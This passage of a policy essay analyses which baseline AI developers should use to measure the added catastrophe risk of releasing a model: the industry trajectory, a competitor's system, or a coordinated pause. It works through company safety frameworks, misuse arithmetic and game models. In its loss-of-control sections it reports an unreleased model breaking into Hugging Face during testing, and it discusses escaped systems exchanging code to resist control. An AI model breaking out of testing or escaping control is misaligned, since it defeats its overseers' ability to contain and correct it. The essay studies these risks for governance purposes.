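"The course the world is already on" does not specify which AI systems the baseline includes. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include current AI systems at all, whether these should include the company's own systems or only its competitors', and how to treat systems that competitors are expected to release.

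Competitors' current systems clearly belong in the status quo trajectory, since they will still be available if the developer withholds its new one. The developer's own earlier systems are a harder case. If it released their weights, they belong in the baseline because nobody can recall the copies. If it runs them on its own computers, it could switch them off, so keeping them available is a separate, ongoing decision with its own added risk. A company that puts these systems in the baseline without comment is treating that decision as if it were fixed.

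The hardest question is whether the baseline should count expected systems. Koessler and her co-authors leave this open, but they warn of a circle of mutual recklessness, and the invented figures show how it could arise. Suppose two developers have similar systems. Ten-year risk is 1.5% if neither releases, 3.8% if one does and 4.0% if both do. As before, a regulator limits added risk to 0.25 percentage points.

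If each developer expects the other to release, each calculates an added risk of 0.2 percentage points (4.0 minus 3.8). Both pass and release, so both forecasts come true. If each expects the other to hold back, each calculates an added risk of 2.3 percentage points (3.8 minus 1.5). Neither may release, so both forecasts again come true. The technology and the rule are the same in both cases, but the resulting risk is 4.0% in the first and 1.5% in the second.

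The test is stricter when it uses probabilities instead of a single forecast. A developer that is 90% sure its rival will release should calculate 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.41 points, which is over the limit. To pass, it would have to be almost 98% sure. A regulator could therefore weaken the circle by refusing to treat "our rival will probably release" as a certainty.

With more rivals, such confidence is easier to justify. If five rivals each have a 60% chance of releasing and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 99%. Assuming that one rival's release is as bad as several, the added risk is then about 0.22 points, and the developer passes. A defender of the trajectory can reasonably say that five rivals are closer to the real industry, with its seven models in a month. But the five decisions may not be independent. Rivals read the same news, answer to the same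 governments and watch one another, so a single event could change all five decisions.

### Whether rivals would act the same way regardless

The decision under assessment could be such an event. When Anthropic defines the kind of comparison it may use to justify going ahead, it refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". These risks are unavoidable for Anthropic only if nothing it does would change them.

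Other parts of the same policy assume that developers do influence one another. Anthropic hopes to spread its recommendations for the industry partly by example. It also promises that if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its own models until it does. Anthropic's behaviour therefore depends on what its competitors do, and if they adopted the same clause, their behaviour would depend on Anthropic's too.

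The spread of safety policies is some evidence that AI companies influence one another. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and they fear that some will now use Anthropic's revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken theirs. But Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Koessler and colleagues recount that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in South Korea to set thresholds for intolerable risk, so some of the eleven may have been keeping that promise. Copying a document is also much easier than copying a pause, so the spread of these policies is only weak evidence that rivals would join a pause.

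Political will might also depend on what developers do. Karnofsky says that support for a slowdown is lacking. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom thezvi quotes, argues in reply that frontier developers help create or destroy that support by telling the public that a pause is or isn't possible. If so, the lack of political will that a company cites is partly a result of its own statements.

A small influence on the other developer's decision is enough to change the result. In the two-developer example, suppose the second developer is certain to release if the first does, but has a 10% chance of holding back if the first withholds its system. The expected risk without the first developer's release is then 3.57% instead of 3.8%, and the release adds 0.43 percentage points instead of 0.2. A chance of just over 2% would put the added risk above the regulator's limit.

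A pause could also make rivals more dangerous. A rival close behind might recruit the paused company's researchers and customers, and cut corners to secure the lead. If that raised the risk without the release to 4.1%, releasing would lower catastrophe risk by 0.1 points, as Anthropic's argument suggests. The added risk therefore depends on how rivals would respond, but a developer that treats their plans as fixed will report 0.2 points in every case. It could instead report the added risk for each response it considers plausible, along with the probability it assigns to that response.

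## Comparing with a competitor's system

In the competitor baseline, a named rival system takes the place of the system being assessed. In the invented example, the system lowered catastrophe risk by half a percentage point relative to this baseline. Companies also compare themselves with competitors to decide how strong their own safeguards must be.

### The case for matching a rival

Suppose 100 people a year want an AI system's help with a biological weapon, and two systems are equally able to give it. The developer's system has safeguards that stop 95% of these people, while the rival's system has none. If all 100 know about both systems and can use either, the 95 people stopped by the developer's safeguards will go to the rival's system, and all 100 will get help. If the developer removed its safeguards, 100 people would still get help.

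Safeguards are also expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring at OpenAI uses roughly 20% extra computing power. If the people a safeguard stops then get the same help elsewhere, the developer could reasonably prefer to spend the money on something that reduces risk. Williams and colleagues criticize the practice but accept that the reasoning is intuitive.

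They also suspect a commercial motive, although no company's safety framework stated one as of October 2025. In September 2026, however, OpenAI openly cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It did so to argue for common standards rather than for weaker safeguards of its own. Williams and colleagues expect strong safeguards to help a company commercially too, by attracting customers and preparing it for later regulation.

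The other half of the case is that a safer system can replace a more dangerous one. If a rival's system is more dangerous, every user who leaves it for a safer one reduces the risk, which could explain the half-point reduction in the invented example. But the people who switch will mostly be ordinary users, because somebody who wants a weapon has no reason to leave a system without safeguards for one that refuses to help. A safer system therefore reduces misuse only if the rival loses so much business that it withdraws or improves its product.

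The replacement argument also does not support weaker safeguards. If a system lowers total risk because it is safer than the rival's, weakening its safeguards gives up part of that reduction.

### What company policies permit

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to a comparison with competitors' models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed provision. The framework classes dangerous capabilities as High if they significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and as Critical if they open up new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

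| Company and period | What another developer has done | What the company may do | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Confirm the facts rigorously; no meaningful increase in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the other developer |
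| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Passed a capability threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; invest in persuading the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made a similar model publicly available with weaker security | Adjust its recommended security level | None in the clause |
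| Meta, February 2025 | Made the same attack possible by other means | Treat its own model as below its critical threshold | None in the clause |

OpenAI's clause applies even if the other developer has developed the dangerous system but not released it. But a system that nobody outside the rival company can use won't help a terrorist, so the argument for matching it holds only after the system is released or stolen. The condition about overall risk should rule out earlier adjustments if OpenAI applies it strictly. However, OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase, so it would have to decide whether, for example, 0.2 percentage points counts as meaningful.

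OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is weaker than it may sound. If the rival's safeguards stop 20% of misusers, a developer whose safeguards stop 95% could let that fall to 25% and still keep the promise. The promise is still useful because, if the rival later strengthens its safeguards, OpenAI has to strengthen its own enough to stay ahead.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself only allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, and only under the conditions in the table. "Critical" also describes what a model can do before safeguards are applied. Under the framework, OpenAI may release a Critical model even if no rival has, if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

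Under a second passage in the framework, which gets less attention, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It bases this on which rival models have crossed the thresholds and on public evidence of their safeguards. The passage does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's conduct affected the judgement, so a competitor's system could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

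OpenAI also uses a different baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. Its High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. A rival's release can therefore change how much protection OpenAI requires, but not whether a model meets the threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time worked in much the same way, with a 2023 baseline.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an emergency. A clearly bad actor had to be scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, AI had to be able to help stop it, and Anthropic had to consult government authorities. The justification was that a more powerful AI system might prevent a disaster. The October 2024 clause was instead justified on the grounds that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be "small".

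Google DeepMind has also changed its wording. Under its February 2025 framework, whether the company adopted its protocols depended partly on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still describes some measures as having much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. This is a claim about how well a safeguard works, and it could equally be used to argue for common rules or for doing less.

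Meta's test goes furthest because it applies before anyone considers safeguards. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning that the attack "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies offer models that could each guide the same attack. If both companies used Meta's test, neither model would reach the critical threshold, because the attack could still be carried out with the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

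### Which clauses survive

Anthropic replaced its clause in the third version of its policy, which it describes as a "comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026). The new version uses the comparison discussed in the previous section, which concerns the whole industry's course more than one rival's safeguards.

OpenAI's clause appears to have remained in force into the autumn of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced a rewrite because, according to Constantin, it thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the existing framework to designate Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and linked to the April 2025 update.

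OpenAI has announced some of what its next Preparedness Framework may contain. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk supported by evidence. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. Its *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November, so it's uncertain whether the rewrite will keep the clause on competitors.

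A developer could use a safety case to argue either that its model's absolute risk is acceptable or that the model adds little to the risk from a competitor's model, so a safety case would not by itself determine which baseline to use. The clause would disappear only if OpenAI required the first kind of argument.

### When total misuse risk stays the same

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for a developer to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without changing total misuse risk. They assume the two systems are equally capable and don't claim the list is complete.

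The first assumption is that misusers know about the rival's system. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in the example know only the developer's system. With the developer's safeguards in place, the other 70 get help from the rival's system and 5% of the 30 get past the safeguards, so an average of 71.5 people a year get help. Without the safeguards, all 100 do. Removing them adds 28.5 people a year, an increase of about 40%.

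Williams and colleagues call this condition questionable, because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. Misusers may also choose a famous product over a more dangerous one they have never heard of, so safeguards on the best-known systems are especially valuable. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which lets the public hold it to account. But misusers could also learn from the announcement that a rival's system has weak safeguards and that OpenAI's have just become weaker. OpenAI could reduce this danger by giving the details only to a regulator, but then the public would learn less.

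Switching must also be easy. Suppose everyone knows about both systems, but 20 of the 100 people lack the equipment or skill to use the rival's system. With the developer's safeguards in place, 81 people get help, and without them 100 do. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, except where the rival's system needs a lot of computing power or is awkward to set up.

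The remaining condition is that using both systems together gives misusers no extra benefit. They consider this unlikely to hold, since one model may be strong where the other is weak. Suppose all 100 people can use the rival's system, which gives each a 1% chance of building a weapon, and that using both without safeguards raises the chance to 1.5%. If the developer removes its safeguards, 100 people still get help, but the expected number of weapons rises from about 1 to 1.5 a year. An assessor who counted only the people with access to a dangerous model would miss the increase.

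Despite the three failures, OpenAI is right that a careless competitor limits how much a developer's own safeguards can achieve. Without the rival's system, the developer's safeguards would stop 95 people a year from getting help. With the rival available and 30 people unaware of it, they stop 28.5. That is still a lot when each person may be trying to start a pandemic, so the developer needs to estimate the remaining benefit before it decides that the safeguards aren't worth their drawbacks.

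### Accidents and loss of control

The argument for matching a rival depends on misusers who look for the weakest system. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, so nobody goes looking for a system that will fail. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and so-called AI psychosis. The total harm from accidents depends on how many people use systems with weak safeguards.

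Suppose a rival has 100 million users and no safeguards, and the developer has 200 million users. Without safeguards, ten users per million come to serious harm each year, and the developer's safeguards prevent nine of those ten cases. In total, 1,200 people are harmed each year, of whom 1,000 use the rival's system. If the developer drops its safeguards because the rival has none, the total rises to 3,000. Most such harms are far smaller than a catastrophe, but the arithmetic would be the same for a larger accident.

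This increase does not appear when the baseline is the competitor's system. If the rival served all 300 million people, 3,000 would also be harmed, so the developer's unsafeguarded system adds no harm relative to that baseline. Yet dropping the safeguards harms 1,800 more people a year. To assess that decision, the developer should compare its own system with and without the safeguards, leaving the rival's system in place in both cases.

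Matching a rival is harder still to defend for loss of control. In the example that Williams and colleagues give, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and a second such model could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one event happens is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)² = 1.99%

The second developer has added 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would have added alone. Ten such systems would bring the total risk to about 9.6%.

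The two systems' failures may not be independent, since developers may share methods that fail in the same circumstances. The total risk would remain 1% if both systems escaped control in exactly the same cases, and would reach 2% if they never failed together. The second system therefore adds between zero and one percentage point, as long as neither affects the other's chance of failing. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped systems could affect each other, for example by exchanging code and strategies, which might make them harder to control.

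Releasing a system that is safer than a competitor's could lower the risk of losing control, but only if the competitor's system goes out of use. Suppose the developer's system has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of control and the competitor's has a 1% chance. If the developer's system fully replaces the competitor's, the risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. If both remain in use and their chances are independent, the risk rises to about 1.5%.

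A system can also cause harm before its release, when it has not yet drawn any users from a competitor. Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing in 2026. OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities and so was not monitoring it. Weaker safeguards at another laboratory would not have reduced this danger. Each developer that trains such a model creates a separate opportunity for an escape, whichever product the public ends up using.

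### European transport and AI rules

People who defend comparisons with competitors can cite transport, where regulators accept comparisons with existing systems. The European principle mentioned earlier, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (translated by Williams and colleagues as "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to match the existing state of the art.

The state of the art ordinarily means the best that current practice achieves. Suppose three metro systems cause one, two and six deaths per billion journeys. The transport principle would require the designer of a fourth to aim for about one, while a rule that allowed each operator to match its worst competitor would permit six. The principle becomes stricter for the next system when one operator becomes safer, whereas a competitor clause becomes looser when one developer becomes more careless.

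An AI company could apply the transport principle by comparing its safeguards with the best that any developer uses for a similar system. This would still be a competitor baseline, but it would use the safest competitor instead of the most dangerous one. The company would no longer have an incentive to look for a dangerous system to compare against, though risk would still add up as more systems are deployed alongside one another.

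European AI law is less definite. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates safety mitigations, which prevent a model from doing or enabling harm, from security mitigations, which protect things such as the model's weights from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, companies appear to be allowed to compare themselves with a competitor for security when the competitor's model is open, but it is less clear whether they may do so for safety.

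Securing a model against theft matters less if anyone can already download another with the same dangerous capabilities, because a thief would gain little. This doesn't hold when the other model is a rival's closed model, which people can use only through the company's own service. The company can refuse requests, monitor users and close accounts, while someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. Google DeepMind's clause refers to "publicly available models", which could cover both kinds, so it may permit weaker security because a closed rival has the same capabilities, even when theft would still add considerable risk.

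Safety mitigations must cover ordinary users as well as thieves, so the problems with awareness, switching, combined use and accidents all apply. A regulator could accept the comparison for security but reject it for safety without contradicting itself.

### Open-weight rivals

The most robust competitor baseline is an open-weight model. A rival can strengthen the safeguards on a closed model or withdraw it, which removes the reason for matching it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a developer can open a proprietary model later but cannot close an open one after its release.

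Whether a rival releases its model's weights can make a large difference to the baseline over many years. The capability from the previous section adds 0.4 percentage points of catastrophe risk a year. If a rival offers it in a closed model and withdraws the model after a year, the baseline includes 0.4 points of risk from that capability. If the rival releases the weights, the baseline includes about 4.0 points over ten years, assuming that defences don't improve. A developer that counts a rival's closed model in its baseline must therefore forecast how long the rival's weak safeguards will last.

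This asymmetry also means that a developer can't justify releasing a model's weights by pointing to an equally capable closed model, because the closed model's owner can still monitor and restrict its use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends more conservative capability triggers for open releases. One of its two publishers, Z.ai, releases open models, so the recommendation goes against a commercial interest.

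An open model's safeguards make little difference to the baseline, because malicious users can remove them by further training. One person who does this can distribute the altered model to many others. OpenAI can therefore keep its promise to stay more protective than the other developer with almost no effort when the other system is open, since nearly any safeguard is stronger than one that users can remove. Most of the constraint on OpenAI then has to come from the condition about overall risk.

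A famous open model probably meets the awareness condition most easily, but switching to it can be harder. The largest open models need substantial computing power and technical skill, so the framework predicts that their misuse at the frontier will come mainly from well-resourced groups. A lone novice may have no practical way to run one, so a closed model's safeguards may still prevent most of the harm from novices, even though a state laboratory could easily do without the closed model. A developer should therefore assess each group separately before concluding that an open rival has made its safeguards redundant.

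Someone with the necessary equipment could also run an altered model and sell access to it, which would make switching easier for everyone else. The conclusion for novices therefore depends on whether such services exist and how easily the authorities can shut them down.

A frontier developer also usually has no open model with equivalent capabilities to cite on the day of release, because open models lag behind the best closed ones. If one appears a few months later, the developer might consider relaxing its safeguards. The earlier assessment would not cover that decision, because the developer would now have to show that the open model could replace its own for each kind of misuser.

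## Comparing with a coordinated pause

The coordinated-pause baseline assumes that all other developers pause, whereas the status quo trajectory and the competitor baseline assume that they continue. In the invented example, the system adds 2.0 percentage points of risk relative to a coordinated pause (4.0% against 2.0%), ten times what it adds relative to the status quo trajectory.

### The case for counting what developers could do together

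If developers could all stop, then they are choosing the risk of continuing. In the example, one developer's decision accounts for 0.2 of the 2.0 points, and the other 1.8 (3.8 minus 2.0) depend on whether the rest of the industry stops too. A developer that uses the status quo trajectory includes those 1.8 points in its baseline. If every developer does this, none of them counts the 1.8 points as added risk, even though they could remove that risk by agreeing to stop.

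David Krueger, the AI researcher who came up with the example of the careless virus laboratory, objects that judging developers by marginal risk is anti-cooperative. He thinks they should obviously be coordinating so that nobody builds AI with unacceptable risks. He is criticizing individual companies less than the acceptance of marginal risk as a policy standard. He also doubts that one company's share of the risk is small, since there are so few companies at the frontier.

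A company can reply that it can't stop the others. That may be true of each company alone, but it's a poor reason for all of them, or their regulators, to adopt a standard that leaves out what they could do together.

### What a pause has to specify

Estimating the risk under a pause requires knowing who takes part. If the pause binds only American companies, Chinese developers can still release comparable systems, so the risk is closer to that of the status quo trajectory.

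The assessor also needs to know which systems and activities the pause covers. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development activities, and other developers do the same once notified. A pause on deployment alone would prevent less, because developers could keep training systems and using them internally. An unreleased model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

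A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports on an open letter, signed by over 50,000 people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until a condition is met. Nobody knows how long such a prohibition would last, so an assessor would have to average the risk over the possible lengths.

An assessor who counts developers can easily overstate compliance. If nine out of ten developers stop and the tenth releases an equally dangerous system, 90% have complied but most of the hazard may remain. The share of the hazard that the pause prevents is a better measure of compliance.

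Finally, the assessor has to say what happens when the pause ends. Developers may have spent the time making their systems safer, or they may have spent it stockpiling chips and training models that they all release at once.

The table below shows how much these last two choices matter. Suppose the pause lasts for the first five of the ten years. Technology already available carries a hazard of 0.15 percentage points a year throughout. Comparable new systems would add 0.25 points a year if developers deployed them now, which gives the ten-year total of 4.0% in the example. The columns differ in the added hazard after the pause, and the cells give ten-year catastrophe risk.

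| Compliance during the pause | Safer systems afterwards (0.10 points a year) | No change in safety (0.25 points a year) | Catch-up surge (0.50 points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00% | 2.75% | 4.00% |
| 80% | 2.25% | 3.00% | 4.25% |
| 40% | 2.75% | 3.50% | 4.75% |

The 2.0% risk used so far assumes that everyone complies with the pause and that safer systems follow it. If compliance drops to 40%, the risk rises by 0.75 points. If compliance is perfect but a surge follows the pause instead of safer systems, the risk rises by 2.0 points to 4.0%, the same as deploying now.

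A short time horizon excludes the surge. Over five years, the risk is 2.0% with deployment and 0.75% with a perfect pause, whatever happens in year six. An advocate of a pause who quotes only these figures leaves out the most important assumption.

### ARIA's game model

Developers or countries are more likely to agree to hold back if they lose little by it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) models this choice as a small game between two players. Each chooses either "safe design", which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, or "mainstream" development. Safe design is milder than a full pause because the players can earn money from the guaranteed systems, but they still have to go without unconstrained AI for T years.

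An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that works as intended is worth 1. The loser of such a race gets 0.1. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident, and safe design has a 0.6% chance. A player who chooses safe design while the other chooses mainstream has a 5% chance of winning.

The value of winning with safe design, α, depends on the wait and on what the player earns during it:

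α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here α₀ is economic competitiveness, the fraction of mainstream AI's returns that safe design earns during the T years. The factor γ discounts the future at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate at the time. The first term is the value earned during the wait, and the second is the value of everything afterwards, when the restriction ends. For a wait of ten years and a competitiveness of 16.9%, α is about 0.66, and the payoffs are:

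| | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

When both choose mainstream, for example, there is a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, and each player then has an equal chance of getting 1 or 0.1. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28.

These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Each player does better by matching the other's choice. If the other chooses safe design, safe design yields 0.66 and mainstream 0.51; if the other chooses mainstream, mainstream yields 0.28 and safe design 0.08. Joint restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what the players expect of each other. With these numbers, a player should choose safe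 design only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do so.

Other values of α change the game:

- Below about 0.28 it is a deadlock, in which both players prefer a race to joint restraint.
- Between about 0.28 and 0.51 it is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better under joint restraint, but each gains by choosing mainstream whatever the other does, so an agreement needs enforcement.
- Above about 0.51 it is a stag hunt, and an agreement can hold if the players can assure each other that they are keeping to it.

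If safe design earned nothing during the wait, the game would be a stag hunt only if the wait were under about 13 years, and it would become a deadlock at about 25. Dalrymple estimated that people at the time expected a 30-year wait and 3% competitiveness, which makes the game a deadlock with α at about 0.23. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which gives an α of about 0.54. His target of under 15 years and over 5% is slightly too loose, since a plan close to both limits has an α of 0.49 and is still a prisoner's dilemma.

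The model is also very sensitive to the 50% chance of an accident, which ARIA chose as a "minimally confident" value and did not estimate from evidence. With α at 0.66, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below about 34%. If it is 10%, and competitiveness stays at 16.9%, the game remains a stag hunt only for waits of up to about two years. More patient players would accept a longer wait. At a discount rate of 1%, which ARIA also considers, the game with a ten-year wait is still a stag hunt when the chance of an accident is as low as about 9%. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the type of game also depends on the probability of doom, and it is a deadlock at very low probabilities if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm from losing. People who disagree about whether a pause is achievable may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

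With the same parameters, the added risk depends heavily on the baseline. If both players choose mainstream, the chance of an accident is 50%. If one switches to safe design, it falls only to about 47.5%, because the other will probably win. If both switch, it falls to 0.6%. A player's choice of mainstream therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk if the rival is certain to race, but 49.4 points relative to joint restraint. Krueger's objection applies here, because a player that assumes its rival will race counts only the 2.5 points and joins in, even where both would prefer restraint.

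Version 2.0 of the thesis, from May 2026, omits the model and its appendix. Ammann does not dispute the arithmetic, but she has doubts about international consensus, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The 2024 parameters are therefore best read as an illustration, not as ARIA's current forecast.

### Whether a pause is within reach

Some of Anthropic's promises resemble a strategy for a stag hunt. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises, as discussed earlier, to delay while it has a significant lead and to match its competitors if all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model.

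The promise to match all competitors is the closest to a coordinated pause, but a single holdout releases Anthropic from it. If there are four relevant competitors and Anthropic is independently 90% sure that each one meets the condition, it is only about 66% sure that all four do, which is hardly the "strong evidence" the promise requires. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen. It would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it thinks third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice.

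In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

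The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the frontier lab employees who signed the open letter do not ask for a stop or a pause. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses their request and describes it as preparation for future coordination. The letter is therefore evidence that many insiders want a pause to be possible but think it isn't yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in much the same position, since none of them can risk slowing down alone.

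Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek wider coordination, including with authoritarian states.

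Amodei isn't asking for a moratorium, so the pause in the table doesn't represent his proposal. Suppose comparable systems arrive one year late and add a hazard of 0.10 points a year instead of 0.25, because developers used the year to make them safer. Ten-year catastrophe risk is then 2.4% instead of 4.0%. The delay itself accounts for only 0.25 points of that reduction, and safer systems in the following nine years account for the other 1.35, so a slowdown that developers spent on other things would achieve very little.

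Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both backed the call, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman did promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are useful in a stag hunt because players need to know that others are keeping their word. But evaluators can only report on limits the companies have agreed to. Amodei acknowledges that some ways of coordinating on pace are legally difficult and will require government support.

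That support was missing in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concludes that the slowdown probably won't happen.

Amodei's own conditions make it harder still, because he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Chinese model in Epoch AI's cyber estimate was only six to seven months behind the frontier, so a slowdown of a year or two among democratic countries alone could use up the whole lead. Amodei backs restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, which might lengthen the lead.

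In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to assume that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If thezvi is right, building the safer systems in the table's left-hand column may take much more than extra time.

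This evidence suggests that a voluntary worldwide pause is unlikely in the near future. Shared inspections, or a slowdown that governments impose on the companies they can regulate, seem more likely.

### What a single company can do with this baseline

A coordinated pause is a poor baseline for one company's decision to deploy, because the company can't bring about a pause alone. If it measured the 0.25-point limit against a pause, it would have to give up its product to reduce risk by only 0.2 points. The status quo trajectory is the better baseline for that decision, provided it accounts for how rivals would respond.

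But companies also decide whether to lobby governments, admit inspectors and make conditional promises. If a company's support for regulation raised the probability of a successful pause by ten percentage points, it would lower expected catastrophe risk by 0.2 points (a tenth of 2.0), as much as withholding the system would. A company that uses only the status quo trajectory would miss this reduction, because its forecast doesn't include a pause.

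### The costs of pausing

A pause has risks besides a catch-up surge. Inspectors who verify it could leak sensitive information, and a government with the power to police every large data centre could abuse that power. New AI systems might also have prevented some catastrophes during the pause. If they would have cut pandemic risk by 0.3 points, the risk in the pause world rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, and deployment adds 1.7 points instead of 2.0.

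The calculation leaves out other losses from a pause. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a five-year pause would lead to many deaths, but the definition of catastrophe used here doesn't cover people who die one at a time of curable diseases. Whoever decides on a pause has to weigh those deaths separately.

Advocates of a pause can answer that existing systems would stay in use, so medical research with AI wouldn't stop. How much that helps depends on which systems the pause covers. Amodei also warns that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but this warning has much less force against a pause that binds those powers too.

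### Regulators choose for everyone

Unlike a company, a regulator with authority over the whole industry can refuse every developer, so its comparison is between 4.0% and 2.0%. If it judges each application relative to the status quo trajectory, it takes its own future approvals as given. Each release then looks almost harmless because the regulator expects to permit the others.

Governments have already kept individual systems off the market. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. Both cases show that a government can impose a delay a company might not choose alone, although neither was an industry-wide pause.

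A national regulator still can't decide for developers abroad whether to pause. If its rules cover systems responsible for 80% of the further hazard, the 80% row of the table applies, and the risk is between 2.25% and 4.25%, depending on what follows the pause. It would need other governments to cover the remaining 20%, which is why Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence.

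## How the choice of baseline changes behaviour: evidence from impact measures

A baseline used to judge a company may also change what the company does. There is little direct evidence of this for AI developers, but computer scientists have tested a simpler version of the problem. They penalised software agents for changing their surroundings relative to a baseline, and some baselines led the agents to behave badly in unintended ways.

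### Impact measures

An impact measure is a penalty on an AI agent for changing its environment relative to a baseline state. It is meant to prevent side effects that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly may break a vase on the way. The designer can't list everything the robot must leave alone, so the penalty covers disruption in general.

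Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. At each time step t, the agent in state sₜ takes an action aₜ and receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks round the vase, because it loses little reward by taking the detour. It still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

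Write sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the state at time t if the agent acts normally for k steps and then does nothing. The three baselines are:

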